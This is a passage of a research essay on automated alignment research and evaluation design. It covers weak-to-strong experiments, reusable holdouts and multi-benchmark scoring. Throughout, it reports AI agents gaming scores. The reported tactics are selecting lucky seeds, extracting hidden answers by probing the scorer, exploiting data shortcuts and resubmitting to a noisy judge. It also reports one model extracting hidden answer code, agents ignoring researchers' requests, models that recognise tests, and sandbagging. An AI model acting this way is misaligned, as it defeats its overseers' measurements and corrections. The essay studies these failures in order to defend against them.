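"Weak-to-strong" here means the student's accuracy. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 64.6%. The student has closed 4.6 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.23. A student as accurate as its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1.

A student can outperform its teacher because it may have already learned the right answers in earlier training, in which case the labels only need to elicit them. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as good as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, it typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when they also trained it to be more confident in its own predictions. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task close to what developers need for training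 assistants.

Since PGR is a ratio, it becomes unstable when the gap is small. In the example above, one percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05. If the ceiling were 62% instead of 80%, the same point would change it by 0.5, and ordinary variation between training runs could produce almost any score. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the teacher scores above the ceiling, and reports no PGR for one pair of models on two of its four tasks.

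Computing PGR also requires correct answers, both to train the ceiling model and to mark the student. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have such answers for tasks that only superhuman models can do. Wen and colleagues call their problem "outcome-gradable", meaning that a program can score the result. PGR is a proxy for the outcome that people care about, successful supervision of systems more capable than themselves, which remains unmeasured.

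### Nine agents and a scoring service

Wen and colleagues used two small open models with a large gap between them, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Each training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the student judged which of two chatbot replies was better. Some test questions came from the same two collections as the training data, and others came from two different collections. Researchers use the second kind, called *out-of-distribution* data, to check that a method works beyond the data it was developed on.

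The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. The agents shared findings on a forum and code in a common store. Wen and colleagues had removed the correct answers from the sandboxes, so an agent sent its student's predictions to a remote service, which returned the PGR. Agents could submit as many times as they wanted.

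Wen and colleagues describe the test set as held out. The agents were never given the answers, but they saw their scores and could use them to choose what to try next, whereas a stricter held-out test would hide the scores too. Wen and colleagues concede that the test set had in effect become a validation set, the data that developers use to pick among methods.

Before the agents started, two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. The agents used 800 agent-hours in total and about $18,000 of computing and model fees, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. With the illustrative accuracies from before, the student would have scored 64.6% with the researchers' best method and 79.4% with the agents', against a ceiling of 80%.

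### The comparison with two researchers

The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could also invent new ones and had the code for the existing ones to build on. Assuming eight-hour days, the researchers also worked only 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. *Takes on automating alignment*, an essay that otherwise supports this kind of research, suggests that people could have beaten the agents by running the same number of experiments.

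That may be right, but it would have been expensive. Chen and colleagues, in their later experiment on fixing alignment failures, paid human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, 112 hours of work would cost $16,800 before any computing, which is close to the agents' total cost, and 800 hours would cost $120,000. The comparison is decent evidence that agents produce more improvement for the money on a problem like this one, but little evidence that they have better ideas than people who are equally free to experiment.

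The agents' 0.97 is also the best of many attempts, so some of it is probably luck, but luck can't explain the whole difference. If the test had 2,000 questions and the agents tried 1,000 methods, all exactly as good as the researchers' best, the luckiest method would score about 0.40. This assumes the same illustrative accuracies and independent attempts.

People also helped the agents by giving them different starting points. Without these, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers, and their best score was a little under three times the human score. But when Wen and colleagues prescribed a workflow, from proposing an idea through planning and coding to a full test, the agents did worse than with no workflow. Without one, they would first run a small experiment to check whether an idea's main assumption held.

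Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, cautions that the researchers deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the result doesn't mean current models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude

An agent that keeps improving one score might pile up tricks that work on only one dataset. Wen and colleagues checked for this by tracking the methods' complexity, which rose with the score at first and then levelled off while the score kept climbing. The plateau is mildly reassuring, but even a simple method can depend on a quirk of the data.

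Testing a method on a different task is more informative. Wen and colleagues took two methods the agents had found on the chat task and applied them to judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct and whether programs were correct. They allowed changes to the training settings but not to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the best result from the human-tuned methods. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on what the student could predict before any training, and the untrained student was much weaker at judging code.

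The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The gain of 0.5 points on a test of which replies people find helpful was too small to distinguish from noise.

The two accounts disagree about which method was tried on the production model. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective one. Wen and colleagues say it was a method based on "EM posterior" labels, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the winning method's 0.97. Their account is more specific and probably more reliable. If it is right, the trial doesn't show how the winning method would perform on a production model.

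The EM method is meant to correct the teacher's mistakes before the student trains on them. It first prompts the untrained student to choose the better reply, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on examples of each kind, and combines the student's prediction with the teacher's label using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, while the teacher picks B and is right 60% of the time on such examples. The combined probability for A is 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61%, so the corrected label favors A. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the cycle repeats once with its new predictions.

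On Sonnet 4, the untrained model's preferences were too weak for this to work. If the student in the example had given A only 52%, the combined probability would be about 42% and the teacher's label would stand. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the question badly, because they had the model choose A or B immediately. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences. Since they tried only one method in one way, the trial is weak evidence against the agents' methods in general. But the result fits a pattern they also saw on code, where a method stopped working once the feature it exploited was missing.

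Even a clear success on Sonnet 4 would not have shown that people can supervise superhuman systems in the same way that small models teach larger ones. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why this may be harder than the experiments suggest. First, a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could learn to imitate its supervisors' mistakes, whereas today's students may not be as good at imitating a small model. Second, today's students have read a lot of human work at or above the level of the tasks, which makes the right answers relatively easy to elicit, and knowledge that no human ever wrote down might be harder to elicit.

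### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found ways to raise the PGR that none of the researchers had predicted, including some shortcuts in the data. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. For the code task, the researchers had collected programs from several AI models so that no single model's style would reveal the answers. The agents worked out which programs came from the same model and which models tended to write correct programs.

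Agents also wrote tests and ran the programs against them to see which ones worked. This defeated the purpose, though it would be sensible in ordinary software work, because the teacher stands in for a person who cannot check the programs this way.

Other agents exploited the scoring service. Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the *seed*. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that happened to score best, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Agents also found the correct answers to the few questions they were least sure of by changing individual predictions and watching how the score changed.

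The agents found various ways to solve the mathematics and code tasks without using the teacher at all, so Wen and colleagues ran the main search on chat data, which was harder to game. Using chat data doesn't protect against lucky seeds or extracted answers, which don't depend on the subject. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries, but they may have missed some, since they kept discovering new kinds of gaming after fixing the old ones.

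Limiting submissions had little effect unless the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and still gamed the score. A commenter on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from the research group Arcadia Impact, had a similar experience with an agent that wrote an image-processing program. He asked for 20 submissions and told the agent that its real goal was a good result on a hidden test it would never see. The last 13 submissions were the same program with different seeds. A limit of ten would have prevented some of this, but it would leave an honest agent with very little feedback.

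The out-of-distribution questions didn't solve the problem either, because methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on them in mathematics and code. Such a test only exposes shortcuts that stop working in the new data. If the most common answer is usually right in both collections of mathematics problems, a student that always picks it will pass. The agents also received scores on these questions, and any test becomes weaker with repeated use. Wen and colleagues recommend giving agents several datasets during the search and then testing their methods on entirely new ones. The later experiment by Chen and colleagues supports using several datasets, since hill-climbing on one benchmark did not produce methods that generalised.

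### Counting a cheat as a failure, a success or nothing

Anthropic's researchers threw out the gamed entries they found. There are other ways to handle such entries, and the choice can change a score enormously. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimated the model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

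GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
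| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and attempts. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge whether the model was dangerously capable. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR reports the review did not change its conclusions.

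None of the three rules is right for every purpose. A company that wants to hand over research should count cheating as failure, because a faked result is useless to it. The choice is harder for someone who wants to know the most a model could do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the cheated attempts removed all the data on several long tasks, because GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on every attempt at them. Those tasks provide most of the information about long time horizons, so the interval is very wide. All three rules also depend on detecting cheating, because testers count an undetected cheat as a success.

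Another difficulty with PGR is deciding what counts as cheating. Extracting answers from the scoring service clearly does. Trying several seeds is normal practice in machine learning, and one of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trained 16 models with different seeds and combined their predictions. That is legitimate because the method uses all 16 models. Keeping only the model with the best test score would exploit luck, though many researchers have done a milder version of this by reporting their best run. Wen and colleagues don't give the best score under stricter or looser rules, so readers can't tell how much the 0.97 depends on how they defined cheating.

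### The case for more scored problems

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which means finding metrics that agents can improve without overfitting. Like Leike, Anthropic adds that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste. On this view, people should spend their time turning safety problems into problems that can be scored. *Takes on automating alignment* gives the case of removing harmful examples from training data, where the score could be the reduction in bad behaviour per example removed.

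frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the LessWrong forum from November, proposes a large benchmark of such problems. AISafetyResearchBench does not exist yet. It would bring together tasks with a number that anyone can check, such as making a model resist attempts to talk it out of its rules, or finding a flaw that someone has planted in a model. There are already benchmarks for particular kinds of safety research, but frmsaul sees nothing as broad or popular as the ones that companies use for research on capabilities.

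A benchmark like this could help researchers decide which tasks to delegate and to which model. It could also show that a new model is surprisingly bad at safety research, possibly because it is *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. frmsaul cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra did this on safety research tasks. frmsaul also hopes that the leading companies would compete for the top score, a race that people worried about AI should welcome.

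frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Some questions are hard to turn into a number at all, such as whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models. Some of the research could also make AI more capable, though frmsaul expects this effect to be small next to the money and talent already going into capabilities.

The proposal does not discuss gaming, and this seems to me its biggest gap.

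 frmsaul suggests that even untrusted AI systems could do this kind of work, because the results are easy to verify. In Anthropic's experiment, checking the number was easy, but someone also had to read the methods to find out how the agents had obtained it. That was still a good bargain, since Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. They doubt that it will last. If developers reward agents only for scores, they expect methods that people struggle to follow, and they suggest training agents to keep their work readable.

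Anthropic also hopes that progress on weak-to-strong supervision could extend automation to problems without a score. If a method worked across many fields, developers could use it to train agents to judge work that is harder to score, such as a research plan. But people can confirm that the method works only on tasks where they have correct answers, and they would have to assume that it also works on tasks that are hard to supervise.

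Arcadia Impact's post describes three runs that complicate the case for scores. In each, four to six Claude agents worked on a safety problem, usually for about 16 hours, and saw their results on a leaderboard. In the most successful run, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that further training wouldn't remove it. They reached the maximum score almost at once, which made the score useless. They then devised harder tests of their own and found a method that passed them. A repeat run went much the same way. Arcadia's researchers think the agents pursued the real aim because they could no longer improve their score.

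In another run, the agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post, which an AI judge scored. They soon noticed that the judge's scores varied at random, so they resubmitted the same text repeatedly, hoping for a high score by chance. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers stepped in and asked for proper research, but the agents mostly kept to their original instruction to maximise the score. In the repeat run, one agent did start gathering new data after a restart cleared its memory of the contest, but it went back to chasing the score once it lost first place on the leaderboard.

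## How held-out tests work and how repeated use spoils them

If a held-out test gives no scores during development, agents cannot resubmit the same work until they get lucky. Suppose organisers draw 1,000 questions at random from a large pool and put them to a finished model, whose developers have seen neither the questions nor any score on them. If the model would lie on 30% of the pool, it will on average lie on 30% of the sample. Luck can move the result in either direction, usually by less than three percentage points, but it does not systematically favour the developers, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased.

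Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that a held-out score reliably estimates performance on new data only while the model is independent of the test data. Developers break that independence as soon as they change a method because of its score, even if they never see a question. A score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, so it reveals up to about ten bits of information about the answers. That amount hardly matters for one score, but the information adds up over 150 scores.

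### From lucky guesses to a learned answer key

If developers choose all k methods before seeing any score, the largest error on n test items is of the order of √((ln k)/n). The logarithm appears because the chance that one score is off by more than ε shrinks roughly as exp(−2ε²n). Testing k methods multiplies the chance of such an error by at most k, which a slightly larger ε offsets. With 150 methods and 1,000 questions, the formula gives √(5.01/1,000), or about 0.07.

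*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives a worst-case error of the order of √(k/n) when each method can depend on earlier scores. With k = 150 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.39. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they are a better guide to how fast the error grows than to its exact size.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that achieves the faster growth on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits k randomly filled answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes the majority answer among them for each question. On average, the kept sheets agree with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 150 sheets and 1,000 questions, the best single sheet would score about 54% on average, and the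 vote about 59%. With 1,000 sheets, they would score about 55% and 71%. On new questions, the vote would be right half the time, because the attacker has learned only about this test's answers.

The formulas differ because of how many methods the developer could end up with. If each reply reveals one bit, 150 replies can lead to 2^150 final methods, and the test has to be accurate for all of them at once. The logarithm of 2^150 is proportional to 150, so k takes the place of ln k.

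Honest analysts can overfit in much the same way. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables that were pure noise. From the variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets, the analyst picked the 500 that predicted it best in the training data and combined them. The resulting model scored over 63% on the held-out data, though no method could do better than 50% on new data.

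### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy called the reusable holdout, which puts a program between the developer and the hidden data. When the developer submits a method, the program compares its average score on the training data with its average on the hidden data. If the two agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, such as four percentage points, the program returns the training score, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. After a set number of these noisy answers, it stops answering. In the pure-noise experiment, this prevented the overfitting.

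Most replies reveal almost nothing about the hidden items, so the number of questions a developer can ask grows exponentially with the number of items. The number of times the developer can overfit grows only with the square of that number. The answers are less precise, however, and the formal guarantee requires a very large test. With the constants in the theorem, keeping 150 answers within ten percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence, with a budget of ten corrections, takes about 14 million hidden items. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than the proof requires, so their experiment worked with 10,000 items, but many safety benchmarks have only a few hundred.

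The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's rule for leaderboards, needs less data because it tracks only the best score. It reports a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if the method beats the previous best by at least that margin. Otherwise it reports the previous best again. With a margin of 0.05, the best score can change only about 20 times, however many methods the developer submits. The error is at most of the order of ((ln k)/n)^(1/3), or about 0.17 in the example. But a method that narrowly misses the record gets the same result as one that fails completely, so an agent gets little information from it.

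The Ladder also suits a single competitor better than a team of agents. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so nine agents with separate ladders would need about nine times as many test items as one agent. They could share a ladder, but then an agent would get no score of its own until it beat the other agents' best score.

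A held-out test also needs to be larger when a method has to do well on several criteria, as safety methods usually do. A method that lowers deception but makes the model slightly less capable may be best under one weighting of the criteria and mediocre under another, so many more submissions can set a record under some weighting. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the required test size grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √k instead of ln k.

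They also attacked four real language-model benchmarks. Their program submitted random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then used the results the leaderboard returned to combine the rules. In one version, the leaderboard published a submission's task-by-task results unless an earlier submission had matched it on every task. In 95% of trials of this version, the program came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. This happened in 49% of trials when the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

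Organisers can also make scores coarser. Mild rounding doesn't help, since Blum and Hardt's attack still works when scores on n questions are rounded as coarsely as 1/√n, or about three percentage points for 1,000 questions. At the time, Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, rounded scores to 0.00001. The coarsest useful reply to a developer is a single bit showing whether a method beat the previous best.

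Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, calculate how accurate scores are under this rule. With 5,000 test items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the seventh new best score is within 4.7 percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence. With 1,000 items and 150 submissions, the same formula gives a margin of about 12 points. They also tested the rule on research agents built on Claude Opus, and across eight datasets the agents did at least as well with one bit of feedback as with full scores. The lost feedback may therefore matter less than one would expect, at least on standard tasks where an agent already has a good idea of what tends to work.

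Even accept-or-reject decisions reveal a little about the held-out test data. For agents that repeatedly modify themselves, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) handles this by dividing a fixed allowance for error among all possible histories of decisions.

Organisers could also delay scores, for example by testing 150 methods in five batches of 30, each with its own 200 questions, and releasing scores only after each batch. The developer would learn nothing about the next batch's questions from these scores, and the error within a batch would be of the order of √((ln 30)/200), or about 0.13. However, the tests would be smaller, and the developer would have to wait between batches and have only four chances to react. For an agent that finishes a trial in half an hour, the wait would be the main drawback.

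The safest choice is a single final test, with an error of the order of √(1/n), or about 0.03. Kaggle similarly ranks teams on one part of the test data during a competition and decides the final order on another. A final test can't guide the work, though. If the method fails and its developers use the result to repair it, they need a new test.

The table gives the order of the error on 1,000 test items, again without constants. The row for added noise uses the improved rate that Feldman and colleagues give for noisy scores.

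| Rule | Order of error | 150 submissions | 15,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods fixed in advance | √((ln k)/n) | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive, with noise added to scores | k^(1/4)/√n | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Ladder, best score only | ((ln k)/n)^(1/3) | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Adaptive, exact scores | √(k/n) | 0.39 | No useful guarantee |

### Overfitting in practice

Reusing tests has done less damage in practice than the worst case would suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares the public and final rankings of more than 100 Kaggle competitions and finds little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. Having many categories also protects a test. On ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 categories, the best attack by Feldman and colleagues gained only about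 three percentage points from 5,000 queries. A deception test with only two categories, lies and non-lies, lacks this protection.

Bertran and colleagues think successful methods generalise because they are simple to describe. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and it largely matched the performance of the agent that had searched with a validation set. They then gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Fresh agents could not reproduce those gains from short descriptions. Testing whether a fresh agent could reproduce a result caught every checkpoint where the agent had exploited the validation data, and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. This test could be an easy way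 to screen an automated researcher's best results.

The record from human competitions is weaker evidence about agents than about people. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which research agents entered Kaggle-style competitions. Choosing each agent's final entry by its hidden test score, instead of its validation score, raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that difference is luck on the hidden test, but *AIRA_2* also attributes it to agents gaming their self-reported metrics and to the use of one validation set for both searching and choosing. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), language models searching for better programs fitted their code to test items they could see, though nobody had prompted them to cheat. The weak-to-strong agents worked out hidden answers from changes in their scores, which a person would rarely have the patience to do.

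### What to hold out

The guarantees so far cover only new questions from the same pool, so organisers may want to hold out more than the questions:

| Held out | False success it catches | False success it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Memorised answers | A shortcut that works throughout the source |
| Data source | Reliance on one source's quirks, such as its writers' style | A shortcut that works in both sources |
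| Whole dataset | Training to one question format | A gain limited to situations both datasets cover, such as short conversations |
| Model | A fix that depends on one model's peculiarities | A fix that fails only on much more capable models |
| Method of measurement | Answers that appeal to one judge | Good behaviour in anything the model recognises as a test |
| Later events | Answers known in advance; good behaviour only in tests | Harm that is rare, hidden or still to come |

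Holding out test items exposes a good deal of overfitting. *CAE-Bench* (2026) tests agents that write programs for engineering simulations. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.21 on the public cases and 42.00 on the held-out ones. On 22 tasks, it got full marks on the public cases but averaged only 66.97 on the held-out ones. Some of the drop may come from differences in physical inputs between the public and held-out cases rather than overfitting.

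Finding no gap between training and test performance proves less than finding one. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) finds almost no difference between the two for models trained by reinforcement learning, and suggests that the datasets may be too repetitive for unseen questions to be a real test. Small leaks can also spoil a held-out test. In the first study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which used Quran recitation data, failure reports printed the expected answers. For the second study, the experimenters removed them, fixed a split of 151 training and 107 test items in advance, and scored the final solutions themselves.

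A new data source did not expose the weak-to-strong agents' shortcuts. New tasks did expose a problem in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), where GEPA, a program for improving agents, made strong gains on one set of tasks, but the gains carried over poorly to a second set. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), however, an agent's improvements carried over to four benchmarks that were not used to select those improvements. Some of the largest gains were in weather forecasting, which none of the selection tasks covered. Both studies tested capability and had fairly direct measures of success. Chen and colleagues also held out whole benchmarks in their August 2026 experiment on alignment failures, where the measures are less direct.

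The order in the table is approximate because the tests catch different problems. For instance, trying a method on a new model with the old questions won't expose a shortcut in those questions. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is an example of holding out the model. A new method of measurement might replace fixed questions with a behavioural audit or readings of the model's internal activity. Later events are arguably the most independent test, since nobody could have trained on them, but they usually come too late to inform the decision. If developers keep adjusting a method after seeing results from any of these tests, that test becomes less reliable, just as a set of questions would.

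### Test material in the training data

Keeping a test from an agent during a project does no good if the test was in the training data of the agent's underlying model. *CAE-Bench* acknowledges that the sources of its held-out cases may have been in the models' training data. A model that would otherwise get 60% of a test right will score 64% if it has memorized the answers to a tenth of the questions. Adding questions from the same source narrows the margin of error around 64% but doesn't bring the score closer to 60%.

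*Gaming Without an Attacker* distinguishes this contamination from test items that an agent sees in its task description. Organisers can remove items from a task description, but not from what a model has already learned in training. In automated safety research, the problem can affect two models. The automated researcher may have memorised the benchmark's questions and write training examples that resemble them. The model it is trying to fix may have learned from discussions of the benchmark which answers count as honest.

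The usual remedy for contamination is to write new questions after the models' training data was collected and keep them private. A model may score lower on the new questions because they are harder. Organisers could check by giving both sets to an older model whose training data was collected before either set was written. If that model does equally well on both, the newer model's lower score on the new questions suggests contamination.

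### Models that recognise a test

A model can recognise a test even when the questions are new to it, because the situation seems staged or a user's request is too neat. For example, a model might misbehave in 20% of situations it takes to be real and 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises a fifth of the test scenarios, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 16.4%. If further training raises recognition to four fifths, the measured rate falls to 5.6%, even though the model treats its users the same as before. An agent that repeatedly adjusts the model to improve this score could select for better recognition without anyone intending it, and new questions in the same style would show the same false improvement.

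The most systematic recent measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use is *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts of 413 evaluations and 333 real uses, and asked several questions about whether each looked like a test. The AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on how well models detect tests unprompted, if the models answer honestly. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

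Other measurements count how often models mention unprompted that they may be in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic saw a rise from 20% to 80% while training Claude Sonnet 4.5, using test scenarios very similar to some the model had trained on. That similarity can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.5 ended up at a similar level after a different training procedure, as Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn points out in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

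Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI warns that their reasoning about oversight may not stay visible in what they write. Researchers therefore also look for signs of recognition inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports such signs in about 29% of audit scenarios. When Anthropic suppressed these internal signals, the model cooperated more with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. It still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models whose signals Anthropic had not suppressed.

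Models that recognise a test do not always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models that stated they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. But it mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That decision seems reasonable even if recognition usually has a small effect, since the evaluator had no way to tell how large the effect was in that model.

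More realistic tests should help, but they are difficult to make. One approach removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the tested model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages, conversations still carried traces of the model that originally produced them. Those traces affected how test-like the conversations seemed to other models.

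## Several benchmarks, capability checks and an independent audit

The five agents that made Gemma-2-2B less deceptive were one of ten teams. Chen and colleagues gave each team a different alignment failure and a small open model that showed it, and used most of the defences described so far. Each team had to improve several benchmarks at once without a clear loss of capability. The best methods were then tested on a hidden benchmark, in a behavioural audit and on a larger model. All ten teams succeeded by these measures, but some of the measures gave conflicting results, and the successes mostly disappeared when a team had only one benchmark to improve.

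In the title of the first version, published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues claimed that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. They have since dropped that word and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, roughly those that public benchmarks already measure. The August version already included this limit later in its abstract, and both versions have the same design and headline results.

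### Scoring several benchmarks together

Each team had three to five benchmarks. The jailbreak team, for example, had to make a model refuse harmful requests that had a confusing string of characters attached, were framed as role-play, or were reworded. Before including a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 answers to check that the scoring was correct and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the task. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and the model's starting scores, but never saw any test questions.

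For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked the model with the most room to improve. That is sensible in a test of repairs, but the lowest scorer among several models is also a little more likely to have scored below its true level by chance, which would make any later gain look larger than it was.

The score on each benchmark is the *headroom closed*:

headroom closed = (score after training − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

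This measure has the same form as PGR, with a perfect score in place of the strong model's ceiling. A model that goes from 40% honest answers to 70% has closed half of its headroom. Chen and colleagues combined the n benchmark figures by taking their *geometric mean*, which is the nth root of their product. Suppose a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 of the headroom on three benchmarks. The ordinary average is 0.55, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05)^(1/3), or about 0.32. If the third benchmark hadn't improved at all, the overall score would be zero.

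An agent therefore gains most by improving on its weakest benchmark. Raising the 0.05 to 0.10 lifts the overall score from 0.32 to 0.40, while raising one of the others from 0.80 to 0.85 adds less than 0.01. But noise in the weakest benchmark also has a larger effect. With 200 questions and a starting score of 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is 7% of the headroom, or 0.07 on the benchmark's scale. A true 0.05 could easily be measured as zero, which would reduce the overall score to zero, or as 0.12, which would raise it to 0.43.

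The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom, as Chen and colleagues report:

| Failure | Headroom closed | Hidden benchmark | Size of larger test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool result) | 79% | An agent using tools | 2 times |
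| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen kind of jailbreak | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | European privacy rules, from a benchmark also used in the search | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from a benchmark also used in the search | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources | 2.7 times |
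| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False assumptions, with the user pushing back | 2 times |

An overall score can hide uneven progress. The winning sycophancy method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its geometric mean across all three benchmarks was 26%, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the third.

The top method from every leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks. This is good evidence that the agents did more than fit particular test formats, though an untrained model is easy to beat. Chen and colleagues also chose hidden benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the visible ones. For example, they regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and the deception team worked only on lying under pressure, so success on the hidden benchmark doesn't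 show that the model lies less in general. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden test was a reserved part of a benchmark that the agents were already using, so it is closer to a set of new questions than to a new dataset.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the leading method with the best score on the hidden benchmark and reran its training on a larger model. The gains held up. But the researchers tested the larger models on the same benchmark they had used to choose the methods, so these trials did not test the methods on new questions. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is still small.

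### What happens with a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether several benchmarks were necessary by giving one prompt injection team a single benchmark to improve. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt injection benchmarks. The negative result means the model did worse on that benchmark than before training. If the score had included all three benchmarks, the geometric mean would have been zero.

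That was one run, but a larger experiment on jailbreaks gave the same result. Three teams of eight agents trained and scored 453 methods in total, with each team working on a different benchmark. Half of the agents on each team closed at least 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the headroom on their respective benchmarks. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team had not seen. For every team, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, and results improved on one unseen benchmark and got worse on the other two.

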